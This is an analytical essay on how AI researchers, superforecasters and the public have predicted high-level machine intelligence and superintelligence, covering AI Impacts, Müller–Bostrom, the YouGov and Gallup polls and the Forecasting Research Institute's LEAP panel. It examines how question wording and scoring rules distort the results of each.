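| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked for the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50% typically give a date 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI typically give 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. After curve fitting, the two wordings give 17 and 34 years, still a factor of two apart. The effect is at least as large for questions about jobs. Respondents asked for a year put a 10% chance 40 years away and a 50% chance 70 years away, while those asked for a probability still gave 10% at 50 years.

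Grace and colleagues found the same effect in every round but do not explain it. One plausible reason is that people take hints from the numbers they are shown. Listing 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that the event could easily be decades off, while asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it eventually will.

Two choices of wording therefore give four different dates, so someone could support either an early or a late date with a real survey result. Adamczewski recommends against reporting a single median year. He merged the answers about tasks with those about jobs, and took the median of the respondents' probabilities where earlier analyses took the mean. His summary gives automation of everything a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, whereas the headline HLMI result gave a 50% chance by 2047.

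He also wants to show the disagreement between experts. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. He is very confident that showing this spread is an improvement, but only moderately confident about merging the two questions. His caution about merging seems right, because if respondents misunderstood one of the questions, a combined curve would mix good answers with bad ones and hide the conflict between them. Still, a range of 55 years represents what the researchers told AI Impacts more fairly than 2047 does.

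### Surveys about superintelligence

HLMI falls short of superintelligence, because a machine that does every task only slightly better than people would qualify as HLMI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about both HLMI and superintelligence for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They write that they aimed to "gauge the perception" and not to obtain well-founded predictions, so theirs is the early survey closest to a study of opinion for its own sake.

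The earlier survey defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts deliberately chose a stricter definition for its 2016 survey, requiring all tasks, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains. The later dates in the 2016 survey therefore don't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic.

Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The question described superintelligence without using the word, although the invitation to the most-cited authors mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Each forecast in this table is the group's median answer.

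| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

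The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and the most optimistic answers, which made the overall results more optimistic. Across all groups, the median chance given for superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 10%. The median answers also gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. Multiplying these gives about a 38% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within 30 years. The total chance of superintelligence by 2070 would be somewhat higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly. Readers sometimes skip the multiplication, add 30 years to 2040, and wrongly conclude that experts expected superintelligence by 2070.

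Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, replied that the questionnaire was biased and that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to tell whether Dreyfus was typical of them.

AI Impacts has asked a similar question in its surveys. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better" than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. These answers are close to those from a decade earlier, even though the expected date of HLMI has moved a great deal.

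In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled established researchers who had been honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He used the word "superintelligence" and gave them Bostrom's definition. Of the 80 who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose "in the next 10–25 years", 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

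His answer options contributed to that result. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given HLMI, a lower bar than superintelligence, an even chance of arriving by 2050, which was 34 years away in 2016. Anyone who agreed with them would have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would someone who expected superintelligence in 2500. The poll therefore shows that hardly any of the fellows expected superintelligence soon, but not how many thought it remote.

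In October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Only 5.9%, or about six people, said that superintelligence already exists, while 22.3% said that AGI does. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random, the true share for superintelligence could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The poll defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. That is looser than Bostrom's definition, which should have made agreement easier. Researchers clearly did not yet widely believe that AI was superintelligent.

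Far fewer respondents now rule out human-level AI, as far as such different samples can be compared. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years, according to Müller and Bostrom. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

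### How the milestone forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but the AI Impacts surveys also cover narrower milestones, and the predicted dates for some of those have passed. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it tried. This makes the forecasts hard to score, because a task may be feasible even though no laboratory has tried it.

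In March 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writing as PatrickL, scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks. He judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, while answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. They were therefore about right on the overall pace but only slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks would come first.

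Some of the forecasts were too late and others too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, but respondents in 2023 still placed that in the future. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across the two surveys, 15 had later expected dates in 2023 than in 2016. The expected dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier.

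Since 2023, the clearest errors have been forecasts that were too late, especially in mathematics. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. The 2023 respondents moved that date to within ten years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human had scored 90. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel some twenty years before it produced publishable new theorems, an order that now looks badly wrong. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, have also been wrong about mathematics.

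According to Müller and Bostrom, 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but a machine might not pass a longer test with expert judges until closer to 2040.

Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense concerns cognitive work, so researchers' recent forecasting errors on mathematics matter more than their errors on laundry. AI advanced in mathematics sooner than they predicted, which is a reason to expect superintelligent capability somewhat earlier than they do, though mathematics has features that most work lacks, such as proofs that a computer can check.

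These surveys are also limited as a measure of perception because respondents can't answer that a task is already done. In 2023 AI Impacts asked again about every milestone from the 2016 survey, including writing simple sorting programs in Python, whether or not its staff thought AI had already achieved it. Because each fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, the respondents' combined 50% date always lies in the future. If the survey offered the answer "already feasible" each year, the results would show researchers coming to recognise achievements one milestone at a time.

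### Researchers who are not forecasters

Building AI systems is a different skill from predicting dates, and studies in other fields have found that subject experts often forecast poorly. Grace and colleagues accept this, and add that their own respondents disagree so widely that few can be near the truth, and that small changes in wording move the result by decades. But they argue that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past progress puts them among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

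The reply about averages is only partly convincing, because averaging removes errors that point in different directions, such as one person's optimism and another's gloom, but not an error that the wording introduces into everyone's answer. Asking ten times as many researchers for a probability instead of a year would produce a more precise estimate with the same bias. The survey's authors caution that the narrower confidence interval in 2023 reflects the larger sample, not a convergence of views.

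The point about familiarity holds up better, if only for lack of a better alternative. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, gave a median of 2043 for AGI in 2023, four years from the researchers' HLMI date. This closeness is weak evidence because HLMI is the harder target, but the practised forecasters' expectations were not very different from everybody else's. Formal models published up to then disagreed far more, with median dates from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

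Researchers may be poor judges of what machines will do in 2047, but that objection matters much less when the subject is perception, because they are still the best authorities on what they themselves believe now. Predicting what their colleagues will believe later is a separate skill. On the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI scientists and high-performing forecasters answer the same questions.

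## What the public expects, and what polls have measured

Pollsters have asked the public when advanced AI will arrive, whether AI is already more intelligent than people, and how much AI worries them. Only the second question directly measures perceived superintelligence. The first is about future AI, and people can worry about AI without considering it intelligent.

### When the public expects advanced AI

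In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that people would build high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years. They published the results in 2019 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can "perform almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". This is a lower bar than in the AI Impacts surveys, where high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task.

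The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers, the public gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than the rest, with medians of 50%, 70% and 73% for the same years, but still much more optimistic than the researchers.

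Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the different definitions explain the 35-year gap, but neither of their reasons is very strong. They think the gap is too large to be due to wording, yet researchers in the same 2016 survey gave dates 77 years apart for "every task" and "every job". They also say that a 2017 pilot study found similar results with the researchers' definition, but the definition they quote from the pilot describes computers that work "with the intelligence of an average human being", which is no stricter than their own.

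Better evidence comes from a 2018 study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which GovAI also reports. The median expert gave an even chance by 2061, and the median reader of a news article about AI gave one by 2039. The public probably expected advanced AI sooner than researchers did, though by less than 35 years. The form of the question probably doesn't explain the public's earlier dates, because Zhang and Dafoe asked for the probability by a given year, and researchers give later dates when asked that way.

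A more recent poll by the consultancy Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. They expected it to be significantly more intelligent than humans by the end of the 2040s. In the same poll, 44% said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence.

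It is now 2026, the public's forecast date. Polls from this year show that few Americans think AI has already surpassed them, but that doesn't mean the forecast failed, because it gave only an even chance.

### Whether AI is already more intelligent than people

The polling company YouGov asks Americans how likely it is that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people", and one possible answer is "It already is". The table shows the answers from three polls, along with the share of respondents in each who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race.

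| Poll | Respondents | "It already is" | Very or somewhat likely | Concerned about human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2024), March | 1,073 | 14% | 44% | 39% |
| YouGov (2025), March | 1,132 | 13% | 47% | 37% |
| YouGov (2026), 31 March to 2 April | 1,099 | 10% | 44% | 45% |

The share who think AI is already more intelligent fell from 14% to 10% in two years. YouGov's margin of error is about four points for answers near 50% but between two and three points for shares this small, so the fall is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The polls do show that the share did not rise, even though an AI model achieved a near-perfect score on the Putnam mathematics competition during those two years. The latest of these polls was five months before OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, so it can't show whether that claim changed anyone's mind.

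In the 2026 poll, 19% of respondents were unsure. Leaving them out raises the "already" share from 10% to about 12%, still far from a majority.

The question is also awkward because it asks about the future, so a respondent who thinks the event has already happened has to notice the one answer that rejects the premise. A few weeks earlier, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about "any technology" instead of AI, and 19% said one had already become more intelligent than people. Some difference is reasonable, because "any technology" includes more than AI. But it is hard to think of another technology that nearly a tenth of the country would consider more intelligent than people, so I suspect much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded.

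YouGov has an older series about robots, which Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) includes among the few sources that allow comparisons over time. Since January 2021, YouGov has asked about a thousand adults twice a year which statement they most agree with. According to Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026), one option is "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans". Agreement with this statement would be a poor measure of perceived superintelligence. Someone who believed that a model in a data centre was superintelligent could still reject it, because most robots are things like factory arms and vacuum cleaners.

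### Which people, and at which tasks

Agreement is much higher when the comparison is with an average person. In July 2026 YouGov found that 33% of Americans thought AI was better at thinking than the average person, 29% thought it was worse and 25% thought it was about the same. 30% thought AI was better than the average college professor, and 29% thought it was worse. Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist, was the only one of 14 individuals in the poll whom more respondents placed above AI (27%) than below it (23%).

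The comparisons partly measure what respondents think of the people named. In the same poll, 52% said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% said it was better than Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to rate AI above members of the other party than above members of their own.

The share of respondents who said AI was better at thinking than the average toddler was 45 points higher than the share who said it was worse. Because the two shares can't total more than 100%, at most about 72% said "better", and more than a quarter of Americans did not put AI ahead of a toddler. Some of them were probably unsure. Others may reject the idea that AI thinks at all and, like the philosopher Edward Feser, accept no performance as proof of intelligence.

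Questions about particular tasks avoid that problem. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks, giving each respondent a random 15 of them. There was no task at which a majority said AI was better. The share who said so was highest for translation, at 47%. It was 34% for creating software, 26% for scientific research, 13% for writing novels and 10% for complex ethical decisions.

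These answers also put a rough upper limit on the share of people who think AI is superintelligent, which none of the polls measured directly. A superintelligent system would have to be "much better" than professionals at nearly everything on the list. On average across the 22 tasks, 5.4% of respondents chose "much better". If a share *s* of the public would choose it for at least nine-tenths of the tasks, those people alone would raise the average to at least 0.9*s*, so *s* can't be more than about 6%, leaving aside sampling error. The true share is probably well below that, because many of the "much better" answers must come from people who are impressed only by AI's translation or programming.

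YouGov also asked about AI's ability a decade from now, and people expected surprisingly little change. The table gives the combined share who said AI was, or would be, much or somewhat better than professionals. The last column comes from an August 2025 poll in which YouGov asked the same question about the coming decade.

| Task | Better now (spring 2026) | Better in a decade (spring 2026) | Better in a decade (August 2025) |
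|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% | 57% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% | 44% |
| Predicting the weather | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| Recommending content | 31% | 35% | 38% |
| Predicting the stock market | 26% | 32% | 41% |
| Diagnosing illness | 22% | 31% | 32% |

Expectations were lower in the spring of 2026 than in August 2025 for all six tasks, by as much as 12 points for translation. Part of the drop may come from question order. In the published 2026 results, the question about the next decade comes right after the one about the present, so respondents may have repeated their earlier answers. In the August results, it follows a different kind of question. Even so, I see no sign in these polls that most Americans expect AI to surpass professionals in all areas by 2036.

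Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found slow movement between 2023 and 2026 towards seeing AI as an equal. The share who said AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. In each case, most of those points went to "about as well" rather than "better". The share who said "better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

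General dislike of AI could be lowering these numbers. Gallup also found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, and people who dislike Ai may be reluctant to call it intelligent. The polls can't distinguish this reluctance from sincere disbelief. A forecaster should allow for both, because the public could keep denying that AI is superintelligent after its abilities are obvious to specialists.

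### Worry about future AI

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread concern about AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI's development rather than stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll by the AP-NORC Center in which 64% held that view.

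These results do not show that people think superintelligence exists. Quinnipiac's question was about future systems. In the spring 2026 YouGov poll, 45% were concerned about extinction and only 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people, so at least 35% were concerned without thinking AI had reached that point. Between 2025 and 2026, concern rose by eight points while the share who thought AI was already more intelligent fell by three, so using concern as a proxy for perceived superintelligence would have given the wrong direction of change.

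People can also fear AI because of who controls it, or because it makes mistakes. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting autonomously. The first fear could be justified even if AI were mediocre, because a criminal could still use it to do harm.

The share who are concerned also depends on the question. Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than YouGov's 45%, and six months of news about rogue AI agents may account for some of the difference. But Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to accept than AI causing the end of the human race, the outcome YouGov asked about. YouGov also recorded 18% as "not sure", while almost everyone in Quinnipiac's poll picked a level of concern.

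### Following prominent people

Many people have little personal experience by which to judge AI. In the spring 2026 poll, 26% of Americans told YouGov that they never use AI tools. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, over half of respondents aged 55 or older said they had only a basic understanding of AI.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) cite earlier studies that found the non-technical public has a poor grasp of how AI works and relies on metaphors and "elite cues", meaning signals from prominent people about what to think. Fisher and Severini's own study is a conceptual analysis of the arguments between people who expect AGI to transform society and people who doubt it, and they did not test these findings on the public themselves.

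Fisher and Severini argue that experts disagree about AGI's effects mainly because they hold different views of history and of how technology changes, not because they know different technical facts. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has attributed his concern about extinction partly to being "mildly depressed". The public and officials may take such a view as a technical finding, which makes the reliance on prominent people more worrying. In May 2023 many AI experts signed a statement warning of extinction, and within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the alarm of "scientists and experts" as a reason to act. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented a deeply divided field as if it agreed.

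Even if people have seen nothing new, the perception date could therefore depend on when well-known figures start to call a system superintelligent, and on how much the public trusts them. In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. A company's chief executive may persuade few of them that a system is superintelligent, while independent scientists or a trusted politician might persuade more.

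Personal experience may matter too. In July YouGov found that people who said they used AI a lot were more likely than others to rate it above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. But people who are already impressed by AI have more reason to use it, so this doesn't prove that using AI changes people's minds.

A pollster could measure how much prominent people influence public opinion. The poll would tell a random half of respondents that a named scientist believes some AI is superintelligent, then ask all respondents whether they think any AI is. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how far people follow that scientist.

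### The same risk as a percentage and as "1 in X"

The answer format can matter even more than the question's wording. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. Respondents who gave a percentage had a median answer of 5%, or 1 in 20. Those who filled in the X in "1 in X" had a median answer of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025).

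The "1 in X" version also gave examples of other probabilities, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, so the two versions differed in two ways, and both could push answers in the same direction. When asked for a percentage, a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 5% because it looks small, and has to use decimals to go below 1%. After seeing the odds of a lightning strike, the same person may find one in several million the natural way to say "very unlikely". I doubt that many respondents had a definite number in mind before they saw the question.

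In the discussion below the post, someone who co-wrote the institute's LEAP report agreed that framing matters but said this result was mostly about the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities. That seems right, and it limits how far the result applies to polls about perception. Respondents don't have to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million to say whether AI is already more intelligent than people. The differences between YouGov's wordings, such as 10% versus 19%, are a better guide to the errors to expect in those polls.

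The warning applies more strongly to the public's forecasts. When people have no settled view, "50%" can mean "I don't know", and Zhang and Dafoe's median of 54% by 2028 may reflect many such answers. The LEAP author said the institute was also testing for framing effects within LEAP, which surveys a sample of the public as well as experts.

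## Expert panels asked what experts will later say

A forecaster can predict what experts will say about AI rather than what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected such predictions in two projects, the first with one philosopher as the eventual judge and the second with a panel of several hundred people. Both asked about AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. They still come closer to forecasting perception than the surveys of researchers and the public do, because experts will later judge the answers.

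### Whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about possible catastrophes. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or extinction risk in general. They worked partly in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations of forecasts. For a question titled "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI", participants gave the probability that Bostrom would do so by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the median answers as of 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

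| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The superforecasters and the experts were fairly close on 2100 but far apart on 2050. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 42%, while the spread among the AI experts roughly tripled. There were five AI experts, so one person changing their mind could explain that increase.

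Bostrom has some advantages as a resolver. He wrote the best-known definition of superintelligence, he follows the field, and a public statement from him would be easy to recognise. But a question with a single resolver depends on that person's peculiarities. If experts come to accept that AGI exists at different times over twenty years, the date by which half of them accept it is fairly predictable, but any one expert's date could fall anywhere in that range. Bostrom could also change his definition, decline to comment, or hold back because he knows that newspapers would report his verdict.

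Bostrom could also die before then, as he would turn 77 in 2050 and 127 in 2100. Yet the superforecasters' median rises by 54 points between those years, so they were presumably thinking about AI and not about whether he would still be alive to comment. The arguments that Hadshar summarises from the tournament's AI questions fit this reading. They include recent progress, possible shortages of training data, wars and deliberate slowdowns, all of which concern the technology.

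Forecasters could not wait until 2100 for their rewards, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards people for predicting the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. It adds another layer of guesswork, because participants who wanted the reward had to predict other forecasters' predictions of what Bostrom would say about AI.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants directly about AGI, which it defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Yet the superforecasters who answered both surveys had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Taken literally, they thought Bostrom was more likely to say by 2050 that AGI existed than AGI was to exist by 2070, so the perception date could come before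 the capability date.

Other explanations are more mundane. The superforecasters may have expected Bostrom to use a looser definition than the institute's. The later survey offered no reward for accuracy, and most of its 78 superforecasters had not answered the Bostrom question. Its answers were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within fifty years, meaning by the end of 2072.

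### How LEAP defines AGI

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same people for their forecasts. At launch, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many questions are about narrower events, such as whether AI will help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

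In the eighth survey (Wave 8), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents estimated how likely it was that more than 50% of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 human performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

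The condition on ability allows a system to fail some tasks in each occupation, but the system must meet the standard in every occupation. If there were 500 such occupations with 20 tasks each, a system could fail two tasks in every occupation, 1,000 in all, and still qualify. It would not qualify if it failed three tasks in one occupation and succeeded at the other 9,997. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, requiring success in every occupation could delay AGI on this definition for years.

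The cost condition can also exclude a very capable system. If a lawyer charges $200 to review a contract, the system may use up to $1,000 of computing to do the same job. A system that needed $2,000 would not be AGI, however well it reviewed the contract. A system that its developer kept private would not be AGI either.

The 90th percentile is only "Expert" on the Google DeepMind grid, two levels below superhuman. A footnote in the institute's post describes a higher threshold, a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is much closer to superintelligence, and a panelist who had that threshold in mind would probably give a later date.

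The published wording also leaves some doubt about whether the "LEAP panelists" who vote include the members of the public. The panel's name suggests that they don't. If they did, the public would outnumber the experts and superforecasters by more than three to one and could settle the question alone.

### Why 2050 is not an ordinary median

The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The institute's heading for this result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which omits the condition and makes the forecast sound earlier than it is.

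The experts' 50% chance by 2050 assumes that agreement comes before 2100, which has an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall median is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so if it rises evenly, it reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

| By the year | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
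|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is approximate, because the median panelist on one question may not be the median panelist on the other. Suppose there are three panelists. The first gives a 95% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a 90% chance that it comes by 2050. The second gives 80% and 30%, and the third gives 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of agreement by 2050 are about 86%, 24% and 10%, with a median of 24%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, but otherwise it may not be. People who think AGI is likely probably tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

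The range from 2039 to 2065 also understates the uncertainty if it covers only a typical expert's own doubt and not disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual doubt and disagreement each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's early forecasts. If the same is true here, and "variation" means statistical variance, the full range would be about 1.4 times as wide, or about 37 years instead of 26.

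The superforecasters' 2047 happens to match the date for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the two aren't directly comparable because the survey's date was an ordinary 50% date. The 2022 tournament is easier to compare because it gave overall chances. Its superforecasters put the chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI at 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. They are about as confident as the tournament's superforecasters that experts will accept AGI by 2100, but they expect it much sooner. The experts' figures for 2050 hardly differ, at 45.5% in the tournament and about 40% in LEAP. The comparison is rough because the definitions and many of the people changed.

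LEAP also offers a cleaner measure of how opinion is moving, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question nine months apart. They rated how large they expected AI's impact to be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

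The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no date for when the public expects AGI. The public's median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. In 2018, the American public expected advanced AI decades before researchers did. The order seems to have reversed, but the questions are different, and LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research.

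A panel that applied its definitions consistently would usually recognize AGI before superintelligence, so on these figures the chance that most panelists will call some system superintelligent by 2050 should be below 40%. It could be higher, because a superintelligent system that was private or very expensive wouldn't meet LEAP's definition of AGI.

### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

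In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of its panelists would say at that time that each one best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer.

In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that even the slow version was demanding. In that version, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It makes a three-minute song that listeners can't distinguish in quality from a major label's, and robots load dishwashers in some homes.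 Bouchard considered this nearly AGI or AGI outright. Respondents could not choose a slower version, and she worried that presenting this one as the minimum would raise their expectations.

One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the "best matching" version, so a person who expected no progress at all could still choose the slow one. He added that some panelists thought the slow version had already come true. A grant-maker who had recommended funding for the institute pointed out that the average expert expected only 28% of panelists to choose "slow", which suggests that few respondents found the slow version an implausibly high minimum. Bouchard answered that if the figure had been 95%, defenders could have said that respondents had not been swayed by the framing, so no result would count against the question.

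She is right about that. Measuring the effect would require a second version of the question that includes a scenario in which AI stagnates, just as AI Impacts needed two wordings to find the gap between "every task" and "every job". Her claim that the slow version was close to AGI now looks weaker, at least for software. By May 2026 METR had measured a model that could complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

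The report's clearer mistake was to say that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", which is a share of a vote rather than a probability. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, explains that the institute scored answers by squared error. Under that rule, a forecaster's best answer is the average share of panelists she expects to choose an option, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 25% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 25 = 37%,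 nearly twice her own probability. If the institute had scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 25%. Under squared error, her best answer equals her own probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, or if the errors she expects from it happen to cancel out.

Few respondents can have done this midway through a long survey, on a question that took up three and a half pages. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread it as asking how likely each version was to be the panel's most common choice. Nobody can tell how each of the others read the question, so the 23% has no clear meaning even with the right label.

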